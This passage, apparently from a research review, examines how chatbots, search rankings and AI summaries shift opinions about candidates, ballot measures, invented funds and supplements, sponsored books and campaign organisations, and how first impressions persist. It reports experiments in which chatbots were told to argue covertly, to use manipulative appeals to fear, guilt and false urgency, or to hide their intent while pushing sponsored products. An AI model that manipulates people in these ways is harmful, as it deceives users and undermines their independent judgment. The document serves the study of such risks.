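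The two explanations differ on what would make a voter harder for a chatbot to sway. If the main mechanism is updating, a few reliable facts about Keller from any source should help. If the main mechanism is counter-arguing, the voter needs facts that answer the chatbot's particular claims, or enough general political experience to see where those claims are weak.

### Unknown candidates in search results

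In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson used candidates who were much less familiar to their participants. They were testing whether a search engine could change votes by reordering its results, so they needed people who hadn't already made up their minds. They asked Americans to choose between the two main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. According to Communications of the ACM, each of the first three experiments involved 102 people from San Diego, who read brief biographies of both candidates and gave a preference before they searched.

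A further experiment involved more than 2,000 people across the United States. Smithsonian magazine reported that all users of the mock search engine, Kadoodle, had access to the same 30 pages. Some participants saw top results favouring one candidate, some saw top results favouring the other, and a control group saw a mixture. Participants gave their preferences before and after searching, and the number choosing the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%.

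That figure is the growth in the number of supporters. If half the participants favoured a candidate at the start, that candidate's share would rise by roughly 19 percentage points, to about 69%. This is still a large effect for 15 minutes of searching. But it isn't directly comparable with the chatbot effects, because it is the change within the groups that saw biased rankings, without subtracting any change in the control group.

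In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure with the 2015 British election. They asked 3,600 people in 39 countries, across three experiments, to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Biased rankings increased the favoured candidate's support by 39.0%, close to the original result. A banner warning that the results were biased reduced the increase to 22.1%, and marking each biased result as well reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect. In the updating model, warnings reduce the weight people give a message, while alternation gives them messages on both sides.

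The effect also seems to occur when people choose between politicians in their own country. *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (Epstein, 2016) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. Most had presumably heard of the parties and leaders, which suggests that being undecided may matter more than never having heard of the candidates.

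Epstein's group later tested topics other than elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used data from 1,137 Americans who had said they held no strong beliefs about their topic. Support for the favoured side rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. In the AI experiment, run in 2016, the 25.0% rise was from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw biased results, or about 13 percentage points.

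Epstein and Li also asked people to rate their familiarity with the arguments from 1 to 10. The averages were 3.1 for both sides of the AI question, compared with 3.6 and 4.2 for the two sides of the fracking question. Opinions moved further on fracking, the slightly more familiar topic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if opinions move further on less familiar topics. But we can't conclude much from two topics with such similar averages, especially as the experimenters had screened out everyone with strong beliefs.

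Throughout this line of research, Epstein and his colleagues used that kind of screening to find undecided people, and did not vary how familiar the candidates were. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) chose Australian candidates for the same reason in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which tested answer boxes and voice assistants on 1,736 Americans. The experiments therefore show that what people see first can move an unformed preference a long way, but not that it would move a settled preference less, though that seems likely.

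Another reason for caution is that Epstein worked on all of these experiments, so the replications aren't independent. Participants in the candidate experiments also couldn't change the search query, and they gave their final preference immediately. Google replied to the 2015 study that it makes no ranking adjustments specific to elections or candidates, but this doesn't address whether a biased ranking would change opinions. Outside the laboratory, though, repetition may increase the effect. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes an earlier experiment in which repeated exposure to similarly biased content on the same simulated platform had an additive effect on undecided voters.

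### Chatbots, candidates and a ballot measure

In December 2025, a team led by Lin published experiments in which chatbots argued about real elections. One experiment used a state ballot measure, which makes the work the closest thing to a comparison of AI persuasion on familiar and less familiar topics.

In the US presidential experiment, about 2,300 people rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained it in writing. They then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that had been given their explanation and argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards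 him.

The largest shift in the research was in a smaller experiment, with 500 participants, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points on average, and support rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics who talked with a chatbot that favoured the measure, according to PsyPost. For comparison, professionally made video advertisements usually move opinions on policy issues by about 4.5 points.

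The movement claim predicts this pattern, because most people in Massachusetts had surely heard far more about Trump and Harris than about a proposed law on psychedelics. But opinion on psychedelics was also less divided by party than opinion on the presidency, as PsyPost points out. A voter could change their mind about the measure without siding with the other party. So the result fits an explanation based on familiarity no better than it fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns can move people on ballot measures. Some voters must also have had a firm category prior about the measure, because they had always opposed legalising drugs.

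The experiments in other countries also count against explaining the difference by familiarity alone. About 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland talked with chatbots about their national elections in 2025, and their ratings moved by about ten points on average. The leading candidates were constantly in the news, so if familiarity were the main cause, the shifts should have been more like those in the US presidential race, but they were much closer to those on psychedelics.

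The candidates could still have differed somewhat in familiarity. Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland were leading candidates who had never won public office, while Trump was running for president for the third time in a row. But voters in Canada and Poland had already seen months of coverage, and it seems more likely that fewer of them had the party loyalty that makes American presidential preferences so hard to change.

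The updating model can't by itself separate the effects of familiarity and polarisation, because both can work through p. Years of information make a prior firm, and so does party loyalty, even in people with little information. The model predicts that loosely held opinions will move further, so whether opinions about unfamiliar targets move further depends on how often they are loosely held. That should be often for an unknown supplement, and much less often for a council candidate whose party is printed next to the name.

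In the US experiment, people moved somewhat further towards Harris than towards Trump. The 2020 result for Biden and Trump was similar. Familiarity is one possible reason, since Harris had become the nominee only that summer. But the pro-Trump chatbot also made more inaccurate claims, and the two groups of supporters may have differed in how open they were to the other side, either of which could also explain the difference.

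These shifts also look large beside the near-zero effects of real campaigning. This is partly because the experimenters paid people for their attention and measured opinion soon after the chat, while Kalla and Broockman mostly studied how campaigns affected choices at or near an election. Ethan Porter, a political communication researcher who wasn't involved, told the New York Times that getting people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment would be very hard. But *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. That is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found on British political issues in 2025.

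### Knowing about politics and knowing about the target

If unfamiliarity makes people easier to persuade, less informed people should move further. Scientific American reports that in the election experiments, people who were less informed about politics overall were the most persuadable. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among British participants who knew less about the issue.

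Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such pattern. In their preregistered experiment, American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model, and some of the models had instructions to argue for one side. On average, participants moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. They moved by about the same amount regardless of how closely they followed the news, how interested they were in politics, or how used they were to language models.

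This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar targets than it might seem. Being used to language models might affect how much weight someone gives a model's message, but it has nothing to do with how much they know about the policy. News consumption and interest in politics are related to the subject matter, but only in general. Someone who reads three newspapers a day may never have heard of Keller, while a neighbour who ignores politics may have served on a school committee with her for ten years. The neighbour would then have a strong prior about Keller and the newspaper reader a weak one, even though the newspaper reader is better informed about politics.

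The two kinds of knowledge could also work in opposite directions. General political knowledge helps people argue back. It also supplies category priors, since someone who knows what the parties stand for can guess a good deal about Keller from her party. Knowledge of the target adds to the prior directly. A study that measures only general knowledge might therefore find that it protects people or that it makes no difference, and either result would be compatible with the claim that opinions about little-known candidates and policies move further. A difference between groups is also harder to detect than an average effect, because each group contains only some of the participants. Aldahoul and colleagues' finding makes a large role for general political engagement less likely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

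The only difference that held up in their pooled data was that people moved less when the model argued against their own party, which is what a firm category prior would produce. In Lin's experiments, by contrast, chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than at increasing support among people who already backed the candidate. The results may still be consistent. A candidate's existing supporters have little room to move up the scale, however open they are to persuasion, while many people have no strong view on a policy even when their party does.

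Aldahoul and colleagues also found that only the models instructed to take a side were persuasive, moving opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to models without such instructions. When the models conversed naturally, the researchers detected no persuasive effect, and they could rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful one. That is reassuring for policy issues, but it may not hold for little-known candidates, because under the updating model the same answer moves opinions of them further. Suppose a chatbot with no instructions to persuade gives an ordinary answer that leans just enough to justify a rating of 56. With the weights from the earlier example, this would move the voter's opinion of immigration by 0.6 points, too little for most experiments to detect, and their opinion of Keller by 3 points.

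## AI advice on new products, investments and organisations

Candidates usually come with a party label, and policies with years of argument behind them. Products and investments are easier to isolate, because researchers can invent one that nobody has heard of and have a chatbot recommend it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed real policies, and others discussed invented investment funds or supplements. This is an imperfect comparison of familiar and unfamiliar targets, mainly because of what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

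### Real policies, invented funds and invented supplements

Each country had three policies, all matters of national debate. British participants, for example, considered whether the government should build high-speed rail rather than expand local transport, and Americans considered whether it should stop funding public broadcasters. The funds came in pairs. In the UK and the US, the pair was a "Global Market Fund" of 500 large, established companies and a "Future Innovation Fund" of newer companies in fields such as robotics and space exploration. In the supplement task, participants picked a health concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two products for it. One worked faster or better but carried more risk of side effects, and the other was slower and gentler.

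Everyone read a short description and gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale measured support for policies, preference between the two products for supplements, and the division of a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, for funds. About two thirds of participants then chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side without revealing its goal. The rest instead turned over six on-screen flip cards, each with a short argument or review that favoured one side. Finally, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus payment.

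The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in both versions of the chats. With explicit steering, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. With non-explicit steering, they did not tell it to manipulate people, and they told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.

Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people switched to the side the chatbot or the cards favoured, and how many who already leaned that way came to hold their view much more strongly. They reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. With explicit steering, 327 of the people who had preferred the other fund switched and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87. With flip cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, but the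 share who switched was less than twice as high with explicit steering (65%) as with flip cards (35%).

An odds ratio of 1 means that the chat did no better than the cards. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Target | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | Policies | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
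| View strengthened | Funds | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| View strengthened | Supplements | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Switched sides | Policies | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Switched sides | Funds | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Switched sides | Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
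| Committed money | Policies | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Committed money | Funds | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Committed money | Supplements | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The chatbot's advantage over the cards in influencing opinions was largest for funds, smaller for real policies and smallest for supplements. Nobody had heard of the funds or the supplements before, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict the size of that advantage.

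### Why funds and supplements came out so differently

With explicit steering, 59% of the people who already leaned towards the favoured supplement came to prefer it much more strongly, compared with 49% for funds. The odds ratio is only 1.04 for supplements but 4.76 for funds, even though the percentages are similar, because the flip cards had almost the same effect as the chatbot for supplements (58%) and very little for funds (17%). The low ratio for supplements therefore means that six short reviews were about as persuasive as a conversation, not that people resisted persuasion.

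Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards may have been unusually appealing. They presented these cards as focus group reviews, with lines such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!" The fund cards gave the views of financial analysts, and the policy cards gave opinions supposedly summarised from search results. Someone choosing a sleeping tablet may well find a satisfied user more convincing than an analyst.

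Participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive in the supplement task. With non-explicit steering, they rated its knowledge of the subject at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for funds and 4.32 for policies, and its repetitiveness at 4.25, compared with 3.90 and 3.22. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's safety training on health may have kept it close to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull.

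Using invented examples could have contributed to this. The only facts about an invented sleeping tablet are the few lines that the researchers wrote, so a chatbot that keeps to the truth can add little. For an invented technology fund, it can also discuss real technology companies, inflation and past crashes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive advantage depended heavily on how many claims it could make, and a chatbot can only make many claims about a new product if there is a lot to say about its category. The shortage of facts might also explain why explicit steering made such a difference for supplements, where it raised the share of people who switched from 41% to 55%. Akbulut and colleagues describe the instruction not to invent misinformation only for non-explicit steering, so the explicitly steered model may have added invented claims. But they didn't test this.

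Explicit steering made hardly any difference to opinions about policies, although it raised the share of the model's replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations because they had checked their automated method only on those. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, as conversations containing them were less likely to end in persuasion. Conversations that cast doubt on other sources or maligned a group were more likely to persuade. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect which participants drew out which tactics.

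### A new fund, but an old preference

The funds were new, but the choice between them was a familiar one, because someone who has never heard of the Future Innovation Fund may have known for decades that they hate losing money. The supplements raise a similar problem. One of the inflammation remedies was synthetic and the other was a plant that people had supposedly used for thousands of years, so anyone with strong feelings about natural remedies had a firm category prior before reading further.

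According to the updating model, firm priors of this kind should have made opinions about the funds hard to change, yet participants changed them readily in the chats. The wording of the question may be one reason. The researchers asked participants to divide the money to maximise profit over five years, which is closer to asking for a forecast than an evaluation. A cautious person can believe that the risky fund will earn more without wanting to own it. Many participants may also have had little idea how to make such a forecast, so a conversation that explained how the funds worked could have changed their answers a great deal. Akbulut and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They also measured participants' attitudes to risk and financial literacy, so further analysis could show whether confident investors changed their answers less.

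Participants' bets are some evidence that the change was more than a guess about returns. Each participant in the fund task could keep an extra bonus of about £1 or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen. With explicit steering, 62% staked some of it, compared with 52% after the cards. But the sum was small, and staking it shows confidence in the whole strategy, not necessarily a liking for either fund.

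In the policy task, participants could donate part of a £3 bonus (or the equivalent) to a campaign group that agreed with their final opinion. The researchers had invented these groups, with names such as Transit Forward and Local Transit First, and didn't allow participants to leave the browser window to look them up. About 15% donated after a chat and 12% after the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. This shows that some people will give money to an organisation they know only from a sentence or two about its aims, even if no chatbot recommends it. It doesn't show how well AI can promote an unknown organisation, because the chatbot had argued about railways rather than about Transit Forward.

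### Opinions only a few minutes old

The DeepMind team recorded participants' "initial" opinions after they had read about the options. Before rating the sleeping tablets, for example, participants learned that one put 90% of users to sleep within 15 to 20 minutes but left 30% feeling groggy the next morning. They had probably done most of their opinion-forming by then. The experiment measured how a conversation, or a set of cards, changed an opinion that was a few minutes old.

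The scoring makes it even harder to find people who had no opinion. The strengthening group includes everyone who started at exactly 50, as well as people who already favoured the side the chatbot would argue for. A participant with no preference between the two funds therefore counts towards the same result as one who had put 80% of the money in the fund the chatbot would argue for, although only the second had an opinion to reinforce.

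A rating counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 80 had to reach 90, and someone who started at 50 had to reach 75. A person who started with no opinion and ended at a moderately favourable 70 therefore counted as unpersuaded, while someone who went from 49 to 51 counted as having switched sides. This is a reasonable way to detect large changes in existing opinions, but it probably misses many newly formed ones.

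It also makes comparisons between targets unreliable. With explicit steering, more people switched on funds (65%) and supplements (55%) than on policies (49%), as the movement claim would predict. But people who start close to 50 can switch with a very small change, and opinions about invented products may have started closer to the middle. The types of target were also tested in separate studies with different people. Everyone received a message, so it is unknown how many would have changed their answer just because they were asked twice.

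Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the supplement and policy tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. A company that tested its chatbot on invented products in one country would learn only a limited amount about how people elsewhere would respond.

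### Choosing a book with a chatbot

Real shoppers have more than two options and can reject all the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to these conditions in a study of 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

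The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and labelled them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time. In the two placement conditions, the sponsored books simply appeared first, while in the other three conditions the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

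The researchers measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The accuracy score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
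| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| The same, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference by itself, and the increase from 22.4% to 26.8% could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a much larger difference, and the effect did not vary significantly between the five models. The labels hardly helped, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could also be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less influential because it had to give up some of its more obvious tactics, but about twice as many people still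 chose a sponsored book as would have done so by chance.

It is unclear how much of this persuasion involved unfamiliar books. Salvi and colleagues asked people how much they read, in what formats and what they look for in a book, but not whether they knew the titles or authors on offer. They built the catalogue from two lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website for readers. Keen readers must have recognised some of those books, and a few had probably already meant to read one. Most people presumably chose a book they hadn't read, but they may already have heard of it. The catalogue also records how many readers have rated each book on Goodreads, so the researchers could use that number as a rough measure of fame to check whether the chatbot was better at promoting obscure books.

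### What a choice shows about an attitude

A shopper choosing among five books may pick one because they like it slightly more than the rest, even without a strong or favourable opinion of it. A chatbot can create that small preference for a sponsored book by making the other four look worse, without improving the shopper's opinion of the sponsored book.

There are signs that the chatbot steered readers partly by putting them off the other books. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats and warnings about the others, then with flat, minimal descriptions of them, and then with linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so the data can't show how much the praise mattered. Because the tactics were left to the models, the associations don't prove that the warnings caused the choices. Still, a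 researcher who saw only the final choice could not tell whether the chatbot had created a favourable attitude to the sponsored book or unfavourable attitudes to the other four.

Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much people valued their choice by offering them a dollar instead of the book. The share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between conditions, which they take as evidence of genuine conviction. That conclusion seems too strong. Over 60% of participants in every condition took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept the book also includes people who resisted the chatbot and chose an unsponsored book, which would partly hide any weaker attachment among those it persuaded. The results do suggest that people didn't particularly regret their choices, since they were about equally confident in all conditions that the book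 would suit them, at roughly 3.8 out of 5.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their mind. With the search engine, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Learning about the steering evidently put some people off the book. They were told why the chatbot had praised it, but weren't told whether the praise was accurate. Their only alternative was cash, so the experiment can't show how many would have gone back to the book they would otherwise have chosen.

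### Support for organisations

Organisations depend on people's attitudes and actions, but persuading people to like a charity may not be the best way to get them to help it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, while a control group chatted about something non-political. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate site.

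The chatbots increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, they also raised support for the organisation behind the petition by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the control group, slightly more than the 0.15 rise in support for the petition itself. People were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a small donation to that organisation rather than elsewhere.

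Opinions improved even though the chatbot's main task was to get a signature. Someone who comes to care about pigs may think better of an organisation that campaigns for them, even after learning very little about it. An unknown organisation could therefore gain support by campaigning for a popular cause.

The experiment doesn't show whether that works better for unknown organisations than for famous ones, because the main analyses don't compare the two. The organisations ranged from Save the Children to much smaller groups such as the Equality Trust. A comparison would also have to separate the organisation from its cause, since child poverty may be easier to argue about than electoral reform, regardless of who runs the petition.

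Effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were not clearly correlated. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, though it was among the most effective at changing attitudes. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because they had so few conditions and all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. But the result is a good reason not to treat petitions, donations or purchases as ratings of a target.

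Attitudes changed most among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased most among people who had. For familiar causes, much of the effect on behaviour therefore came from getting existing supporters to act. A completely unknown organisation has no supporters of its own, though it may be able to mobilise people who support its cause. A new supplement has fewer sympathisers, which could be one reason why so few people in the DeepMind experiments would give up part of their bonus to try one.

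### Summaries of products and people

Most of the chatbots above had instructions to persuade. On policy issues, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasive effect from models without such instructions. But an AI summary of product reviews may influence people even when nobody intends it to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025) reports that people were "32% more likely" to want to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the original.

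Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 70 people read either original reviews of common consumer products or AI summaries of them. For positive reviews, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals. The difference is about 31 percentage points, so the "32%" appears to refer to points rather than the relative increase, which was 60%.

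The proposed explanation is that summaries change the tone of the original text. According to Live Science, the AI models altered the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. They also tend to rely too much on the beginning of a text, so if a review opens with praise and mentions a broken hinge in the last paragraph, the summary may leave out the hinge.

This is a large effect from a small experiment, and several things could have produced it. The summaries were shorter than the reviews as well as being written by AI, and people may find any short, tidy account more convincing than a long, rambling one. Comparing the AI summaries with summaries written by people would separate these explanations. The participants also only said what they would buy and spent no money. They knew the kinds of product involved, but it is unclear whether they knew the particular models, so the result can't show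 that summaries matter more for unfamiliar products.

Alessa told Live Science that the same shifts in tone could affect how people are perceived, for example when schools use AI to summarise applicants' profiles. None of the experiments described here tested this, since their targets were policies, funds, products and organisations, but the concern is plausible. An admissions officer reading a summary of an unknown applicant is much like a shopper reading a summary of a review, and may be less likely to check the original if there are hundreds of applications to read. A summary could also hurt an applicant by leaving out the achievement that made them stand out. If an interview follows, however, the officer can form their own opinion of the applicant, a chance the shoppers in the experiment did not have with the products.

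## How first impressions last when new evidence arrives

Someone who gets a good first impression of a supplement from a chatbot may later come across a report that it doesn't work. In the updating model, a new opinion is loosely held, so the report should move it a long way back. But this prediction depends on the person reading the report, taking it at face value and giving it the weight it deserves. Psychologists have found several ways a first impression can interfere with these steps. Their experiments didn't involve AI, and most used invented people, groups or objects, so participants started with no opinion of them.

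### Early facts can change how later ones read

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch read a list of six traits to two groups of students and asked for their impressions of the person it described. One group heard that the person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, while the other heard the same words in reverse order. Students who heard the good traits first generally formed a better impression. Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones, since an intelligent person's stubbornness can seem well reasoned. Other psychologists, notably Norman Anderson, later proposed that people pay less attention to words near the end of a list.

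If first impressions last because people pay too little attention to new evidence, getting them to read it carefully should be enough. But careful readers may still misjudge the evidence if their first impression changes what it seems to mean.

Labels can change how people interpret evidence. In *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, Wyer describes two experiments from 2010 in which people learned that someone was either a skinhead or a cancer patient, and then read about that person's ambiguous behaviour. Inattention, for example, might seem rude in a skinhead but look like tiredness in a cancer patient. The experimenter then told the skinhead group that the person actually had cancer. Participants quickly changed the opinion they reported, but indirect measures still detected a negative reaction unless participants reread the descriptions with the new label in mind. Wyer considers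 the two experiments too small to settle the matter, and later ran larger ones.

Expectations about a group seem to work in a similar way. *Implicit Person Memory* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2022), a review of research on automatic impressions of people, describes a 2003 study of ambiguous behaviour by Black and White people. Participants whose automatic reactions favoured White people read the same behaviour more negatively when a Black person did it. A voter who dislikes Maria Keller's party might hear that she fought the planning office for three years and conclude that she is difficult, while a supporter of the party concludes that she is determined. These expectations should matter much less when the evidence is clear, as with a conviction for fraud, which both voters would interpret in much the same way.

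### People don't learn about what they avoid

A first impression can also last because the person never sees further evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two supplements to buy gets an answer within seconds and may not look further. Wyer cites evidence that people with a strong "personal need for structure", a preference for simple, clear-cut ways of seeing things, tend to draw conclusions from little information and are unlikely to fit new facts into them.

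Stopping early can preserve a good impression as easily as a bad one. Avoidance mainly preserves bad ones. Suppose one note-taking app deserves a rating of 80 and another deserves 20, and a chatbot gets them the wrong way round. It tells 100 people that the good app is bad, so they rate it 20 and never try it. It tells another 100 people that the bad app is good, so they rate it 80, install it and find out what it is like. Their rating drops to 20. Both apps now have the same rating, and only the people who were wrongly enthusiastic have learned anything. (If a tenth of the first group try their app and a tenth of the second group don't, both ratings average 26.)

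Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this idea with a computer game. Players had to survive in a world that contained only beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating some kinds gave a player ten units of energy, while eating others took away ten. Players lost one unit per turn regardless, and could learn a bean's effect only by eating it. After the game, 88 students sorted the beans into good and bad. They were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

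The second experiment counts against the explanation that bad experiences are simply more memorable. Half of its 208 players also saw what each bean they turned down would have done. They learned the good and bad beans equally well, while the other half again did better on the bad ones. In another version, where good beans gained ten points and bad ones lost only two, players tried more beans than when the stakes were reversed, and the difference between how well they learned good and bad beans was smaller.

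The fifth experiment is the most relevant to persuasion, because its 75 players began with advice about something they had never seen. A handwritten note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, told some players that round beans with few speckles were good and others that they were bad. In each case, the advice was true for some players and false for others. Players wrongly told that the beans were good ate them at first, but by the fourth encounter they were avoiding them as often as players who had received an accurate warning. Players wrongly told that the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them, and at the end they judged these beans far less accurately than any other group. A few tried the beans anyway, and trying them was strongly related to judging them correctly.

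This happened only when the advice was convincing. In an earlier version with a milder note, the pattern appeared only among the roughly half of players who followed the advice at the start.

False bad impressions lasted in this game because players lacked evidence, not because they resisted it. When players in the second experiment saw the outcomes of the beans they had rejected, the learning gap disappeared. A reliable review might do the same for someone who has ruled out an app. Good impressions may also be harder to correct outside the game, where trying something doesn't always reveal the truth. A person who takes a supplement for a month may not be able to tell whether it did anything, and voters can't try out a council candidate before the election.

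People can also avoid each other, and Denrell's sampling model in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) starts from the observation that they are more likely to keep meeting someone they like. Suppose Keller is pleasant at half of her meetings, and 100 voters each meet her once. Fifty have a bad experience and avoid her afterwards. The other 50 meet her again, and 25 of them have a bad experience.

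| | Only good experiences | One good, one bad | Only bad experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People avoid her after a bad first meeting | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Everyone meets her twice | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Nobody in the example misjudges what they saw, but avoidance doubles the number of people who have had only bad experiences of her. The second row is like the exception in Denrell's model, where people who see someone often, whether they want to or not, are more likely to change a bad first impression. The model therefore predicts that people will think better of those who live or work near them. *Undersociality*, a paper on why people are less sociable than would be good for them, also lists this one-sided learning as one reason people underestimate how warmly others will respond.

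Avoidance may be the best reason to expect bad impressions of unfamiliar targets to last. Someone who decides against an unknown supplement may never come across it again, whereas someone who dislikes a government's immigration policy will keep hearing about it from the news, friends and opponents. This is an inference from how avoidance works, because neither the bean experiments nor Denrell's model compares familiar with unfamiliar targets.

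The bean game also showed that bad impressions can spread to similar things. When a new bean was equally similar to good and bad beans that players had already encountered, they were more likely to call it bad than good. This happened even among players who had seen every outcome. A bad experience with one unknown company could therefore lead people to think badly of a similar one that has done nothing wrong.

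### Easier to form than to reverse

Even after people accept new evidence, part of their first impression may remain in reactions they don't report. An explicit evaluation is the opinion someone gives when asked, while an implicit evaluation is one that researchers infer indirectly, usually from reaction times.

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, names from group A share a key with good words such as "excellent", and names from group B share the other key with bad words such as "murder". In another round, the two groups swap keys. Researchers infer that someone who is faster in the first round implicitly prefers group A.

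In *Easier Done Than Undone*, Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) used the test to study preferences between two imaginary peoples, the Niffites and the Luupites. They studied how such preferences form in the first two experiments and tried to reverse them in the other two.

In the first study, some schoolgirls in Southampton read a story in which one group invaded and massacred its peaceful neighbours. Others saw the names of group members 240 times, each time just after a good or bad word. The rest were only asked to suppose that one group was good and the other bad. Supposing produced a clear preference both in what participants said and on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), although the researchers had expected it to have much less effect on the IAT. However, only 32 participants remained after the researchers excluded 14 girls who had mixed up the groups.

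In the second experiment, which had a final sample of 64 students, the researchers first created a preference between two other groups, the Jebbians and the Haasians. They then asked half of the students to assume that the Niffites and Luupites were equivalent to these groups, while the other half repeated the whole procedure with the new names. The implicit preference was about as strong in both halves.

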